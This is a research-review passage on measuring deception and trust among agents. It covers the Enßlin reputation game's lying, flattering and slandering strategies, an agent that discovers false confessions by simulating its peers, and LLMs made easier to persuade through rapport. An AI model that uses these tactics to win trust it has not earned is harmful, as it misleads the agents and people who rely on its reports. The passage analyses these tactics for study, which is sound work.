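The usual summary of an agent's standing is its average reputation, but an average of 0.7 alone doesn't show whether the agent deserves that score or a much lower one.

Excess reputation corrects for this by subtracting the agent's actual honesty. Enßlin and colleagues propose essentially the same quantity as a measure of power, because they reason that an honest agent can do little to steer others' beliefs, while a frequent liar whom everyone believes can do a lot. In the 2023 follow-up, one agent predicted how each possible message would affect its reputation and sent the most promising one. It told the truth in about 14 per cent of its conversations, yet its reputation was around 50 per cent, an excess of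 about 36 percentage points. The excess can also be negative, as in the baseline runs of the original game, where an agent that was honest 97 per cent of the time had an average reputation of about 65 per cent.

An agent's reputation can exceed its true honesty without any skill at deceiving. An agent that always lies starts with a reputation of 0.5, because nobody has evidence about it yet, so its excess is 50 points before it sends any messages. Researchers therefore need to compare a calculating agent with one that lies equally often but in a less calculated way. In the follow-up, an ordinary agent with a similar rate of lying ended up with a reputation close to its true honesty, so the calculating agent's choice of messages seems to account for most of its 36-point excess.

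Excess reputation also doesn't detect misleading truths. An agent that sends only misleading truths has an honesty of 1, which no reputation can exceed. This problem hardly arises in the reputation game, where an honest message conveys the sender's whole belief about its topic, but it would arise in most conversations between language models.

Enßlin and colleagues also report how often an agent's reputation exceeds 0.95. If a receiver counts no lies, the sender needs 19 honest messages to pass that threshold, and a single detected lie raises the requirement to 38. The measure identifies agents that the others hardly question any more. But an agent that stays at 0.94 scores zero, and one that is honest 97 per cent of the time deserves a reputation above 0.95. The measure can also rank strategies differently from average reputation. In groups of three, the strategy that gave a dishonest agent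 the highest average reputation was not the one that most often took it above 0.95.

To measure how unsettled a group is, Enßlin and colleagues define "social chaos". Let xᵢⱼ(t) be agent *i*'s estimate of agent *j*'s honesty at time *t*, and let x̄ᵢⱼ be the average of that estimate over the whole run. Then

chaos = √ average of (xᵢⱼ(t) − x̄ᵢⱼ)²

where the average covers all pairs of agents and all moments, including each agent's estimate of itself. Suppose a group has only two beliefs to track. Birch's estimate of Alder alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, so it is always 0.2 away from its average of 0.6. Cedar's estimate stays at 0.3. The squared deviations are 0.04 and 0, their average is 0.02, and the chaos is the square root of that, about 0.14.

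Volatility isn't necessarily bad. If Birch's estimate of an honest colleague climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, Birch is learning the truth, but this one belief still contributes a deviation of about 0.12. A group that held the same false opinion throughout would score zero, as would a group whose members held fixed beliefs that conflicted, because the formula only measures how much each belief changes over time.

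These measures record an agent's standing and how stable it is. They can't show how the agent gained that standing, so they can't distinguish a reputation Alder won by lying from one it won by flattery.

### The trust game

For agents that keep no counts, researchers can use the trust game, which economists developed for people. Two players, Birch and Alder, each start with, say, 10 dollars. Birch decides how much to send to Alder, and the experimenter triples it. If Birch sends 6 dollars, Alder receives 18 and decides how much to give back. If Alder returns 9, Birch finishes with 13 dollars and Alder with 19.

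Alder is free to keep everything, so the amount Birch sends measures how much it trusts Alder. The share Alder gives back, here 9 out of 18 or 0.5, is called the return ratio and measures Alder's trustworthiness. Birch gains from sending money only if the ratio exceeds one third. In a meta-analysis of games between people, the average ratio was 0.372, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.12.

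*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses the game to find out what return ratio a language model expects before it knows anything about the players. This expectation, called a prior, corresponds to the first row of the table above. But the Beta formula assumes that every value is equally likely at the start, whereas a language model has picked up expectations from its training.

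Yan and colleagues showed a model the results of five games in which one player had sent another 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars, and asked what share the second player would return in a new game. They used a program to generate five new results from the answer, showed these to the model, and asked again. Each answer depends partly on the five results and partly on the model's expectations. Only five results pass from one step to the next, so the influence of the starting figures fades while that of the expectations remains. The researchers ran 270 chains of these steps for each of 20 models, starting from nine different return ratios. The chains typically settled within 20 steps.

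The priors differed considerably between models. GPT-4.1's was closest to the human distribution. The priors of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast put returns lower than people give, and those of some models, including Qwen2.5-72B, had two separate peaks. To check the method, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play the game and tried to predict how much it would return. Its own elicited prior predicted this only slightly better than the human prior, with a typical error of 0.119 compared with 0.127. Assuming that all ratios are equally likely gave an error of 0.161.

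They also varied the description of the player who sends the money. GPT-4.1 predicted a return of about 0.18 if that player was described as neither warm nor competent, 0.20 if only competent, 0.35 if only warm, and 0.45 if both. These predictions concern how well others repay a warm person, so they bear only indirectly on whether a warm manner would make Birch trust Alder, since Alder would be the one receiving the money.

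The players in these games exchanged no messages, so the experiment involved no deception or manipulation. It measured how much the players trusted a peer before that peer had a chance to influence them.

### What language models say and what they do

Asking an agent how much it trusts a peer is much easier than having it play games. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answer predicts the agent's behaviour. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and collected the outputs in July 2025, so newer models may behave differently. In each test, they measured how much one copy of a model, the receiver, trusted another copy, its partner.

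They tried to build trust in three ways:

- **Rapport.** The partner made small talk with the receiver for three turns each. There were eight versions of the partner's instructions, which recommended compliments, humour or empathy, for example. For each version and model they generated 50 conversations and drew on these at random.
- **A script.** The receiver's memory contained one of six prewritten conversations of the same length, such as a chat between two gaming friends.
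- **A standing instruction.** One of five texts told the receiver about the partner, for example that it was a long-time collaborator. They tested each text both alone and together with rapport.

This makes 24 variants. After each one, the researchers measured the receiver's trust by one of three methods and compared the result with the same model's score in a fresh conversation.

Stated trust was measured with a questionnaire adapted from a psychological one for couples and others in close relationships. It has 18 questions in three groups, on whether the partner is dependable, whether it is predictable, and whether the receiver has faith in it in new situations. The receiver answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

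Twelve games tested financial trust, each with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000, for a total of 36 questions. Some resembled the trust game. Others asked the receiver to lend money at interest, to choose between cooperating and defecting, or to share a windfall with the partner. Sharing a windfall doesn't require relying on the partner, so that game measures generosity more than trust.

The third measure was susceptibility to persuasion. The partner argued against the receiver's default answer, and Buyl and colleagues counted how often the receiver changed it. They used 434 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 questions about which of two politicians had done more good. For any given question and model, the text of the argument was the same in every variant, so any increase in changed answers after small talk could not be due to a better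 argument.

Small talk clearly made the argument more persuasive. Without it, the argument changed 36 to 78 per cent of the yes-or-no answers, depending on the model. Averaged over the models, each version of rapport added 16 to 18 percentage points, and rapport combined with a standing instruction added up to 25. Every version also raised the faith receivers expressed in their partners, by 6 to 15 points. But in the games with a 1,000-dollar budget, seven of the eight versions lowered the amount receivers were willing to commit, by up to 10 points.

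Buyl and colleagues then tested whether the variants that improved one measure most also improved the others most. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the 24 variants in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Stated trust | Games, $10 | Games, $1,000 | Games, $100,000 | Persuasion, yes-or-no | Persuasion, politicians |
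|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dependability** | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| **Faith** | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| **Predictability** | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 |

Fourteen of the 15 correlations are negative, though most are weak. Tests of the same kind agree much better, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two persuasion tests and correlations between 0.34 and 0.64 within the questionnaire. Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models about their trust can be misleading. They suspect the stated trust comes mostly from social cues and the models' habit of telling others what they want to hear.

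Three of the scripts present the two agents as old acquaintances (gaming friends, partners in a podcast, a therapist and a client), and the other three present them as strangers getting to know each other. The gaming script raised stated faith by 16 points and susceptibility on the yes-or-no questions by 12. A script in which the agents ask about each other's background raised faith by only 2 points but susceptibility by 16, and it lowered investments at the highest stakes by 12. On both persuasion tests, each script about strangers had more effect than any script about old acquaintances. If receivers gave way because they trusted a friend, we'd expect the opposite.

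The correlations compare variants, so they don't show that an agent which professes more trust behaves less trustingly. With 24 variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.4 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Only two of the 15 correlations in the table are that strong, both for the 1,000-dollar games, and it wouldn't be surprising for one to be that strong by chance.

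The questionnaire scores are also coarse. Each is based on six questions and three models, so changing one answer by one step on the seven-point scale shifts the score by almost one percentage point. This kind of noise pulls correlations towards zero, which could explain many of the weak correlations in the table, but it doesn't explain the −0.54 well.

One standing instruction told the receiver that it was open to persuasion by its partner, and another told it that it wanted to learn from a more experienced model. A receiver that then changes its answer may only be following its instructions. The results for rapport avoid this problem, but Buyl and colleagues compared them with a fresh conversation, not with an equally long exchange on a neutral subject. Perhaps any earlier conversation makes these models easier to persuade, whether or not it builds rapport.

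Behavioural trust is not a single quantity either. Correlations between the games and the persuasion tests ranged from −0.04 to −0.26, so the two kinds of behaviour agreed with each other no better than with the questionnaire. Buyl and colleagues point out that people's trust also varies by domain. Someone may confide in a friend but not lend him money. A researcher who wants to know whether Cedar will accept Alder's reports should therefore test that directly, because Cedar's opinion of Alder and Cedar's generosity would not be reliable substitutes.

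In this report's terms, the rapport resembles manipulation more than deception, because small talk makes the same argument about the moon more effective without adding any evidence about the moon. The scripts and standing instructions did present a fictitious relationship as real, but the experimenters introduced that relationship themselves and didn't measure whether the receivers believed in it. They also counted every changed answer as a sign of trust, whether the answer got better or worse.

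### Trust that matches honesty

A higher score on any of these measures is not necessarily an improvement. Yan and colleagues make this point about people who use language models. Because the models are fluent even when they are wrong, users who trust them fully will rely on them too much, but users who trust them too little will miss out on useful help. The same applies between agents. An agent's trust in another should match the other's honesty, so researchers must know how honest that agent is to interpret a measurement of trust.

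Suppose Alder is honest in 30 per cent of its messages and Cedar in 90 per cent, but Birch estimates that both are honest in 85 per cent. If Birch then discovers several lies, it may trace them to Alder, or it may become wary of every agent.

| | Trust in Alder (honesty 0.30) | Trust in Cedar (honesty 0.90) | Average trust | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the discovery** | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
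| **Birch traces the lies to Alder** | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| **Birch becomes wary of everyone** | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Average trust falls from 0.85 to 0.62 in both cases. If Birch has traced the lies to Alder, the fall is a healthy response, because Birch now judges both colleagues almost exactly right. If Birch has become wary of everyone, it still overrates Alder and has stopped believing an honest colleague, which damages the group. Reporting only that deception reduced trust by 23 points would not distinguish these outcomes.

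Excess reputation averaged over the agents is 0.02 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. When Birch is wary of everyone, it overrates Alder by 30 points and underrates Cedar by 26, and the two errors almost cancel. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the figures for honest and dishonest agents separately, or by averaging the size of the errors regardless of direction, as in the last column.

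However, errors of similar size can differ in cost. In the earlier example, a test order cost Birch 200 euros and a bad supplier 1,000, so it paid to check any report with more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Assume that a report is wrong exactly when it is a lie. Before the discovery, Birch checks nobody, and each of Alder's reports costs it 700 euros on average instead of 200. Once it is wary of everyone, it checks both colleagues, and spends 200 euros on each report from Cedar when accepting it would have cost 100 on average. The average error has barely changed, but Birch's needless costs have fallen from 500 euros to 100 for each pair of reports. If test orders were expensive and bad suppliers did little harm, general suspicion could easily be the costlier mistake.

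Comparing Birch's trust with Alder's true honesty shows whether that trust is accurate, but not whether Birch reasoned well. Suppose Alder has sent eight messages, three of them lies that Birch had no means of detecting. Birch counts eight honest messages and arrives at a trust of 0.9, although only five of the eight, or about 63 per cent, were honest. Its trust is too high, but it fits the evidence Birch had. If a few compliments from Alder then raise Birch's trust to 0.97, that evidence doesn't support the extra 0.07. Successful deception can thus open a gap between trust and honesty even when the receiver reasons well, while successful manipulation of trust opens a gap between trust and the evidence. An experimenter who can read Birch's counts can measure both gaps, but with a language model it is much harder to establish what trust the evidence would justify.

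Where agents often mislead with true statements, Birch would do better to track how often Alder's reports leave Birch with a correct belief than how honest Alder is, even if Birch could measure that honesty perfectly. By this measure, the six delivery dates count against Alder, although they are all true.

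## Which communication strategies earn a dishonest agent a good reputation?

A dishonest agent can choose whom to talk to, what to talk about and how to lie. Enßlin and colleagues tested combinations of these choices in their reputation game. They had one agent play a hundred runs with each strategy against the same two mostly honest agents, and recorded its reputation with them. Even when the agent never told the truth, its reputation averaged about 0.4 or more, and with some strategies it occasionally rose above 0.95.

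### The rules of the game

The main version has three agents, Black, Cyan and Red. Black is honest in 97 per cent of its messages and Cyan in 80 per cent. Red is the liar, and its strategy changes. At the start, no agent knows how honest any agent is, including itself.

In each round, every agent starts one conversation by picking a partner and a topic. The topic is always the honesty of one of the agents, possibly one of the two talking. Suppose Red picks Black to talk to about Cyan. Red makes a statement about Cyan's honesty, Black replies with its own, and then both update their beliefs about Cyan, each other and themselves. A run of 300 rounds has 900 conversations and 1,800 messages, of which Red sends about 600.

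A statement is a pair of counts like those the agents store, and an honest sender passes on its own counts. Enßlin and colleagues call an agent's estimate of its own honesty its self-esteem. An agent always knows when it is lying, but it also adjusts its self-esteem when others tell it how honest they think it is.

Agents divide their peers into friends and enemies. When Cyan hears a statement about itself, it compares that statement with the median of the latest statements about itself from its other peers. If the new statement is more favourable than the median, the speaker becomes a friend, and if it is less favourable, an enemy. With three agents, there is only one other statement to compare it with.

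When an ordinary agent lies, it exaggerates its own honesty and that of its friends, and disparages its enemies. It does this because it benefits when others believe the agents that praise it and disbelieve those that criticise it. When it lies about an agent that is neither a friend nor an enemy, it tells a "white lie", which repeats what it thinks the receiver already believes.

### How to construct a lie

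Liars in the final version of the game start from what they think the receiver believes and shift it slightly. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm's *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* (2022), a shorter account of the game, mentions that liars in an early version distorted their own opinions instead, and that this failed completely. Receivers are suspicious of messages that differ a lot from what they already believe, and a distorted version of the sender's opinion tends to differ more than an honest statement does.

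Suppose Alder and Birch play this game, and Birch has counted eight honest messages and two lies from Alder. Alder's reputation with Birch is then 0.75. If Alder has guessed these counts correctly, it might claim to have sent 14 honest messages and two lies, which corresponds to a reputation of 0.83.

Birch looks for three clues when it judges this claim. The first is blushing, which makes Birch ignore the message and count a lie.

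Birch also checks whether Alder has described itself as less honest than Birch thinks it is. Liars normally exaggerate their honesty, so Birch would treat such a statement as a confession and accept it as certainly honest.

The third clue is surprise, meaning how much Birch's belief would change if Birch adopted the message. The researchers calculate this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Alder's claim has a surprise of about 0.29. If Alder had claimed 100 honest messages and no lies, the surprise would have been about 7.9.

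Birch divides the surprise by a scale of its own, which gives the relative surprise *S*. If Alder has neither blushed nor confessed, the probability that Birch assigns to the message being honest is

credibility = 1 / (1 + 0.9 × (S² / 2) × (1 − r) / r)

where *r* is Alder's reputation with Birch, and 0.9 is the chance that a liar doesn't blush. Every agent's scale starts at 1. At that scale, Alder's modest lie has a credibility of 0.99 and the extravagant one has a credibility of 0.10.

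The following table gives the credibility for other combinations.

| Sender's reputation | S = 0.5 | S = 1 | S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

A good reputation lets a liar tell larger lies, because a sender with a reputation of 0.9 can make a claim three times as surprising as a sender with a reputation of 0.5 and be equally credible.

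Some groups disagree more than others even when everyone is honest, so a fixed scale wouldn't work. Instead, each agent sets the scale by dividing the median of its last ten surprises (leaving out zeros) by the square root of π. This makes the scale adaptable but also easy to exploit, because a stream of exaggerated self-praise can raise it. If the last ten surprises triple in size, a surprise that was three times the scale is now equal to it. The credibility of a claim that surprising, from a sender with a reputation of 0.5, rises from 0.20 to 0.69, even though the receiver has learned nothing new about the claim or the sender.

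Agents use the same scale to set the size of their own lies. They choose the size at random, with an average of 0.3 times their scale. An agent that hears many surprising messages therefore tells larger lies, which raise its peers' scales and make them tell larger lies too.

Agents also can't undo the damage when they catch a liar. Once Birch accepts a claim, it merges the claim into the two numbers it stores and can't remove it after discovering that the source was dishonest. *Simulating Reputation Dynamics and Their Manipulation* (2023), a further paper on the game, describes this kind of compression as unavoidable for any mind with limited capacity, and as one reason the agents are vulnerable to deception.

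### The strategies

The researchers built Red's strategies from simple components. An ordinary agent picks its partners and topics at random. The deceptive agent does the same but lies in every message. The clever agent also lies in every message, but has a better theory of mind. All agents use guesses about their peers' beliefs to construct lies, and the clever agent also uses them to detect lies. It compares each message with what the sender probably believes and with what the sender has been trying to make it believe, and judges which is the closer match. This should make its guesses about its peers more accurate and its lies better targeted.

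The other three strategies are extensions of the clever one, so they also involve lying in every message.

| Red's strategy | Partners it seeks out | Topics it raises | How it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, deceptive, clever | Anyone | Anyone | Praises itself and its friends, runs down its enemies |
| Manipulative | The least reputed | Always its partner | The same, but also praises whoever it is talking to |
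| Dominant | The most reputed | Itself, in two thirds of the conversations it starts | Praises itself and its friends, runs down its enemies |
| Destructive | The most reputed | An enemy, if it has one | Runs down its enemies, tells white lies about everyone else, and never blushes |

Red chooses its conversation partners at random, with probabilities that depend on how honest it thinks each one is. If Red puts Black's honesty at 0.9 and Cyan's at 0.6, the dominant Red starts 60 per cent of its conversations with Black, because 0.9 is 60 per cent of the total of 1.5. The manipulative Red uses the shortfalls from 1, which are 0.1 for Black and 0.4 for Cyan, so it approaches Cyan 80 per cent of the time.

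Enßlin and colleagues modelled the manipulative, dominant and destructive strategies loosely on Machiavellian, narcissistic and sociopathic personalities. One passage of their paper leaves the choice of partners out of the destructive strategy, but the full list of strategies includes that choice.

### How much reputation the liar gains

The paper gives the ordinary Red's honesty as 0.27 when it introduces the default, but as 0.14 when it reports the hundred runs. The lower value fits the results better. In those runs, the ordinary Red's self-esteem averaged 0.16 and its reputation about 0.2. If its honesty had been 0.27, its self-esteem would, oddly, have ended up below both what it observed of itself and what others thought of it.

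The choice of honesty value affects whether the ordinary liar has any excess reputation. If its honesty is 0.14, others overrate it by about 6 percentage points, but if its honesty is 0.27, they underrate it by 7. The choice doesn't affect the other strategies, because they all set Red's honesty to 0.

| Red's strategy | Average reputation | Time above 0.95, compared with clever |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 0.2 | Not reported |
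| Deceptive | About 0.4 | Not reported |
| Clever | About 0.4 | 1 |
| Manipulative | The highest, so above 0.45 | Nearly 5 times |
| Dominant | No higher than clever | 10 times |
| Destructive | About 0.45 | Does not reach the top |

Red's reputation doubles when it stops telling the truth altogether, because it then never confesses. The ordinary Red sometimes says honestly how dishonest it is, and under the rule about confessions, the receiver accepts this without any doubt. In one run with less critical receivers, Red confessed twice to Cyan, Cyan passed the news on to Black four times, and Red's reputation never recovered. When Red always lies, its peers catch it blushing about 60 times in a run, yet its reputation averages 0.4, not far below the 0.5 that every agent starts with.

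This advantage probably depends on what the agents talk about. Red's rare honest messages hurt it most when they are about its own dishonesty. But if Alder were usually dishonest and sometimes gave Birch the correct price of a carton, those messages would make Alder look more honest.

The clever agent earned almost the same reputation as the deceptive agent. Better lie detection and a more accurate understanding of its peers made little difference as long as Red chose its partners and topics at random.

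The manipulative strategy gave Red the highest average reputation, which was still rising when the runs ended. Red's flattery makes Cyan regard Red as a friend, so when Cyan lies about Red, it exaggerates Red's honesty. Cyan lies in a fifth of its messages and Black in only 3 per cent, so Cyan has more opportunities to lie on Red's behalf. This explains why Red seeks out peers with bad reputations.

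The rules suggest that flattery also helps Red's reputation more directly. If Red's praise is only slightly better than Cyan's opinion of itself, it causes little surprise, so Cyan counts it as another honest message from Red. Enßlin and colleagues didn't measure how much of Red's gain came from this and how much from its friends' lies.

Self-praise is a riskier strategy than flattery. In about half of its runs, the dominant Red talked about itself so much that the group quickly settled on an opinion of it, and it could no longer reach a high reputation. In the other half, opinions were much more volatile, and Red reached the top in about a fifth of those runs, or roughly ten out of a hundred overall. When the strategy works, it is because Black believes Red and sincerely passes on the good opinion. Black nearly always says what it believes, and others tend to trust it.

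*Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* describes one of the successful runs. Red was already the most reputed agent after about 250 messages, but its self-esteem was still low because it knew it was lying. Black and Cyan kept telling Red how honest it was, which greatly surprised it. Red's surprise scale grew, its lies became more extreme, and the other two agents' surprise scales grew too. Between about the 750th and the 1,250th message, Black's reputation collapsed at times. The turmoil ended only when Red came to believe it was honest and its peers' praise stopped surprising it.

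In another run of the dominant strategy, Red's scale grew to about a hundred times its usual size. In this way, the weakness in the scale can help a liar that has no plan to exploit it. The dominant agent's program only has Red talk about itself to the agents with the best reputations, and contains no instruction to confuse its peers.

The figures for the highest reputations may come from very few runs. If the dominant Red reached the top in about ten runs and spent ten times as long there as the clever Red, the clever Red's share could come from one or two runs. The twofold difference between the manipulative and dominant agents is also uncertain for this reason. The averages are more reliable because they use all hundred runs.

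The destructive Red had the second-highest average reputation, but its reputation slowly declined and mostly stayed around 0.5. It often had a better reputation than the other two because it had ruined theirs. But it is also the only one of these liars that never blushes, so its peers miss about 60 chances per run to catch it, and its white lies about itself cause very little surprise. We therefore can't tell how much its attacks contributed to its own reputation.

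### What happens to the honest agents

Black often has a bad reputation even when Red uses no special strategy. In the hundred ordinary runs, Black's reputation averaged about 0.65, even lower than Cyan's 0.7 or so. Black's average combines two different outcomes, since its reputation was most often either around 0.93, close to what it deserved, or around 0.33.

Enßlin and colleagues call the second outcome the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. An honest agent says what it believes, whether or not the receiver agrees, while a liar starts from the receiver's own opinion. If both agents have a reputation of 0.5, an honest message with a relative surprise of 3 has a credibility of 0.20, while a lie with a relative surprise of 0.3 has a credibility of 0.96. The receiver mostly counts the honest message as a lie, which lowers the sender's reputation and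 makes its next message even less credible.

The check that protects agents against exaggerated lies also punishes honest agents for disagreeing, so it works well only if most disagreement comes from liars. A liar can benefit from this weakness in the receivers without saying anything about Black.

The dominant Red made the problem worse by directing most of its self-praise at Black, whose opinions moved away from Cyan's. Black's reputation then fell below 0.05 so often that these values formed a separate peak in the results. Black's reputation was usually lowest when Red's was highest.

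Oddly, when Black's reputation was already low, it tended to be somewhat better in the more volatile runs. This is plausibly because everyone's surprise scale grows when opinions change rapidly, so Black's disagreement stands out less.

The manipulative Red harmed the other two in a less obvious way. Its flattery raised their self-esteem above their true honesty. It also made them enemies, because each compared what the other said about it with Red's praise. Cyan's honest opinion of Black was nearly always less favourable than Red's flattery, so Black came to regard Cyan as an enemy, and Cyan came to regard Black as one for the same reason. After that, whenever either of them lied, it disparaged the other.

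Judged by self-esteem alone, flattery might seem good for the group, but its effect on the flattered agents' reputations is less clear. Enßlin and colleagues write in one place that the reputations of Black and Cyan were lower than with the clever Red, and in another that all reputations were generally higher. They also report that these reputations varied more, and that Cyan reached very low values almost as often as Black, probably because Red talked to Cyan more.

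When Red was destructive, both honest agents often lost their reputations entirely. Red also thought less and less of them, even though it had made up the accusations, because it treated a friend's belief and repetition of its claims as new evidence. Its opinion of Black fell further than its opinion of Cyan because Cyan, when it was Red's friend, was dishonest enough to join the attacks on Black.

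### Larger groups

The researchers repeated the experiment with four and five agents, first adding Yellow, which is honest in 31 per cent of its messages, and then Blue, honest in 35 per cent. All the special strategies still raised Red's reputation, but by less than in groups of three. The destructive strategy now produced the highest average, while the manipulative and dominant strategies were still better at reaching the very highest values.

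The reputations of the dishonest agents also rose and fell together, more so in the group with five agents. Enßlin and colleagues suggest that liars befriend each other more easily, and that each benefits from the confusion the others create.

But the group of five also had a larger share of mostly dishonest agents than the group of three (three of five, compared with one of three), so the new ranking could be due to the group's size or to its larger share of liars. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to add honest agents in some runs. They leave the effect of the group's composition to future research.

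Some other results also depended on the group being small. With three agents, Red, the liar, tended to have a better reputation in runs where opinions were volatile, particularly when it was manipulative or dominant. This correlation was not visible with four or five agents, so we shouldn't conclude that liars generally benefit from volatile opinions.

### Flattery, lying or both?

The manipulative agent has a higher average reputation than the deceptive one, but both lie in every message, so these results don't show that manipulation works better than deception. Comparing the manipulative agent with the clever agent shows how much flattery and the choice of partners add to constant lying, but not what manipulation would achieve without deception.

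The flattery is also a lie under the rules of the game. Red takes what it presumes is Cyan's opinion of itself and reports a better one, regardless of what Red believes. This can bring Cyan closer to the truth if Cyan had underestimated itself, but on average Cyan ended up overrating its own honesty. In this report's terms, Red's flattery is usually both deception, because it deliberately creates a false belief, and manipulation, because it exploits the rule agents use to choose friends.

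The other comparisons vary different things:

- From ordinary to deceptive, Red's honesty falls from 14 per cent to zero, so this comparison is about deception alone. Red's average reputation rises by about 20 points.
- From deceptive to clever, only Red's lie detection and its picture of its peers improve. The average hardly changes.
- From clever to dominant, Red changes its partners and topics but still lies every time. The average doesn't rise, but very high reputations become more common.
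- From clever to destructive, Red changes its partners, its topics and the content of its lies, and also stops blushing. The average rises by about 5 points.

Enßlin and colleagues did try some of the components separately, with a Red that was otherwise ordinary. Seeking out reputed partners, talking about itself, attacking enemies and lying without blushing did little or nothing for Red's reputation. Only flattery and constant lying had a clear effect, and both made Red lie more often. (The flattering Red never tells the truth to its partner about its partner, which is the topic of every conversation it starts.)

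These runs come closest to testing Red's choice of partners and topics without additional lies, and they suggest that this choice alone achieves little. But the paper presents only one run for each component. That is weak evidence, because tiny rounding differences between computers can visibly change the outcome after about 1,000 messages, although they don't noticeably affect the statistics. No set of runs tested an honest flatterer.

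### An agent that simulates its peers

In all of these strategies, Red follows fixed rules about whether and how to lie. In *Behavioral Influence of Social Self Perception in a Sociophysical Simulation*, Red chooses for itself. This is the calculating agent that told the truth in about 14 per cent of its conversations, while the others judged it honest in about half of them. It played against two ordinary agents in 100 runs of 300 rounds each.

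Before each message, Red considers four options: its honest opinion, a favourable lie, an unfavourable lie and a white lie. It makes copies of what it knows of the receiver's mind and uses them to work out how each message would change Red's reputation there. It uses another copy to test what would happen if it lied and blushed. Suppose that a favourable lie would give Red a reputation of 0.80 if it succeeded and 0.70 if Red blushed, and that the truth would give it 0.77. Red expects the lie to give it 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.79, so it lies.

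When Red talks to Black about a third agent, Cyan, it also considers what Cyan might later tell Black about Red. If Cyan is a friend, Red benefits from making Cyan look trustworthy.

Sometimes the calculation favours a lie that makes Red look worse. Suppose Alder uses this strategy, and Birch has counted eight honest messages and two lies from it. Alder describes itself as slightly less honest than Birch thinks, and Birch takes this for a confession. Birch adds, say, 0.1 to its count of lies because of what Alder said, but adds 1 to its count of honest messages because it assumes confessions are always true. Alder's reputation rises from 0.75 to 0.76.

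Such a false confession is deceptive, because Birch now wrongly believes that the message was honest. It is also clearly manipulation, because it exploits Birch's faulty rule of treating every unflattering self-description as certainly true. Without that rule, the trick would lose its special advantage. The trick resulted from the search for the best message, and nobody programmed it into Red as a strategy.

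The strategy depends on how well Red knows its peers' beliefs, and Red's reputation was higher in runs where its estimates of those beliefs were more accurate. A lie is better than the truth only within a narrow range around what the receiver believes. Red's guess about that belief was often off by more than the width of this range, in which case no lie would have worked. As a result, Red reached nearly the highest possible reputation in some runs, while in others the group exposed it as a liar.

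Red, which simulates other minds, has a much better reputation than an ordinary agent that lies about as often, but much of this advantage may come from avoiding damaging honesty rather than from predicting what others will think. The ordinary agent makes honest confessions at random, while Red makes them only when they help. In the original experiment, the deceptive agent never confessed and didn't simulate its peers, yet its average reputation was about 0.4. Its excess reputation was therefore about 40 points, slightly more than Red's 36. The two experiments differ in other ways, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Testing Red and the deceptive agent in the same set of runs would help show how much of Red's advantage comes from simulation.

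### What the game leaves out

Enßlin and colleagues say they chose the strategies ad hoc, and that their numerical results are possible scenarios rather than proof of general relationships. Other choices would have changed the results. For example, they set the average size of a lie to 0.3 times the liar's surprise scale, although they had found that smaller lies gave deceptive agents better reputations. A better-designed liar might therefore do better than any they report.

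The small number of agents matters because Red starts only one conversation per round, whatever the group's size. It can flatter each of two peers every other round, but each of 20 peers only once every 20 rounds. The friendship rule is also too crude for large groups, so the researchers developed a version with degrees of friendship for them.

Restricting the agents to a single topic probably affects the results most, because it leaves them no outside facts to check a claim against. Cedar could compare Alder's reports with the carrier's tracking data, but Black can't look up how honest Cyan is. The only solid evidence comes from blushing and confessions, and one of those can be faked. If the agents also talked about deliveries, an honest agent who disagreed with the group could turn out to be right, and its reputation might recover.

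The agents also can't recognise a peer's strategy. They track how honest a peer is and what it seems to believe or want, but they can't represent the fact that Red flatters everyone it meets. If Black and Cyan could quote Red's messages to each other, they would find that Red praises whichever of them it is talking to. Agents that run on language models could easily quote messages in this way.

Finally, agents in the original game keep the same strategy throughout, so Red never drops a failing strategy and Cyan never copies a successful one. Enßlin and colleagues suggest that agents could learn strategies by trial and error or by watching one another, but leave open under what conditions malicious strategies would then develop on their own.

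## When does deception spread through a population of agents?

Agents in evolutionary game models can change their strategies, unlike those in the reputation game. Each agent follows one of a few strategies, meets other agents and collects a score. From time to time it compares its score with another agent's, and the further it is behind, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. A successful strategy therefore becomes more common, but this changes the mix of strategies that agents meet, and the strategy may stop being successful.

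For software agents, copying could represent companies replacing their purchasing agent with the kind that earns more for their competitors, so deception can spread this way even if nobody wants it.

McNally and Jackson (2013) argue in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* that cooperation can make deception profitable. Agents that cooperate only with cooperators need to recognise cheaters, and deception makes cheaters harder to recognise. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) models this with two kinds of cheater. Cooperators recognise open cheaters with some probability, while deceitful cheaters give up part of their payoff to pass as cooperators. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and the disguise reduces this by 0.3. If cooperators recognise 20 per cent of open cheaters, open cheating earns an average of 0.8 per encounter and deceit earns 0.7. If they recognise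 60 per cent, open cheating earns only 0.4, so deceit is more profitable.

### Deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators

*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) introduced the Deceiver's Game, which has three strategies. Deceivers send whatever information will lead others to a false belief. Truth-tellers are honest and check nothing. Investigators are also honest, but give up some of their payoff to verify what others tell them. In the packaging example, Alder is a deceiver, Birch is a truth-teller, and Cedar is an investigator until Alder's flattery turns it into a truth-teller.

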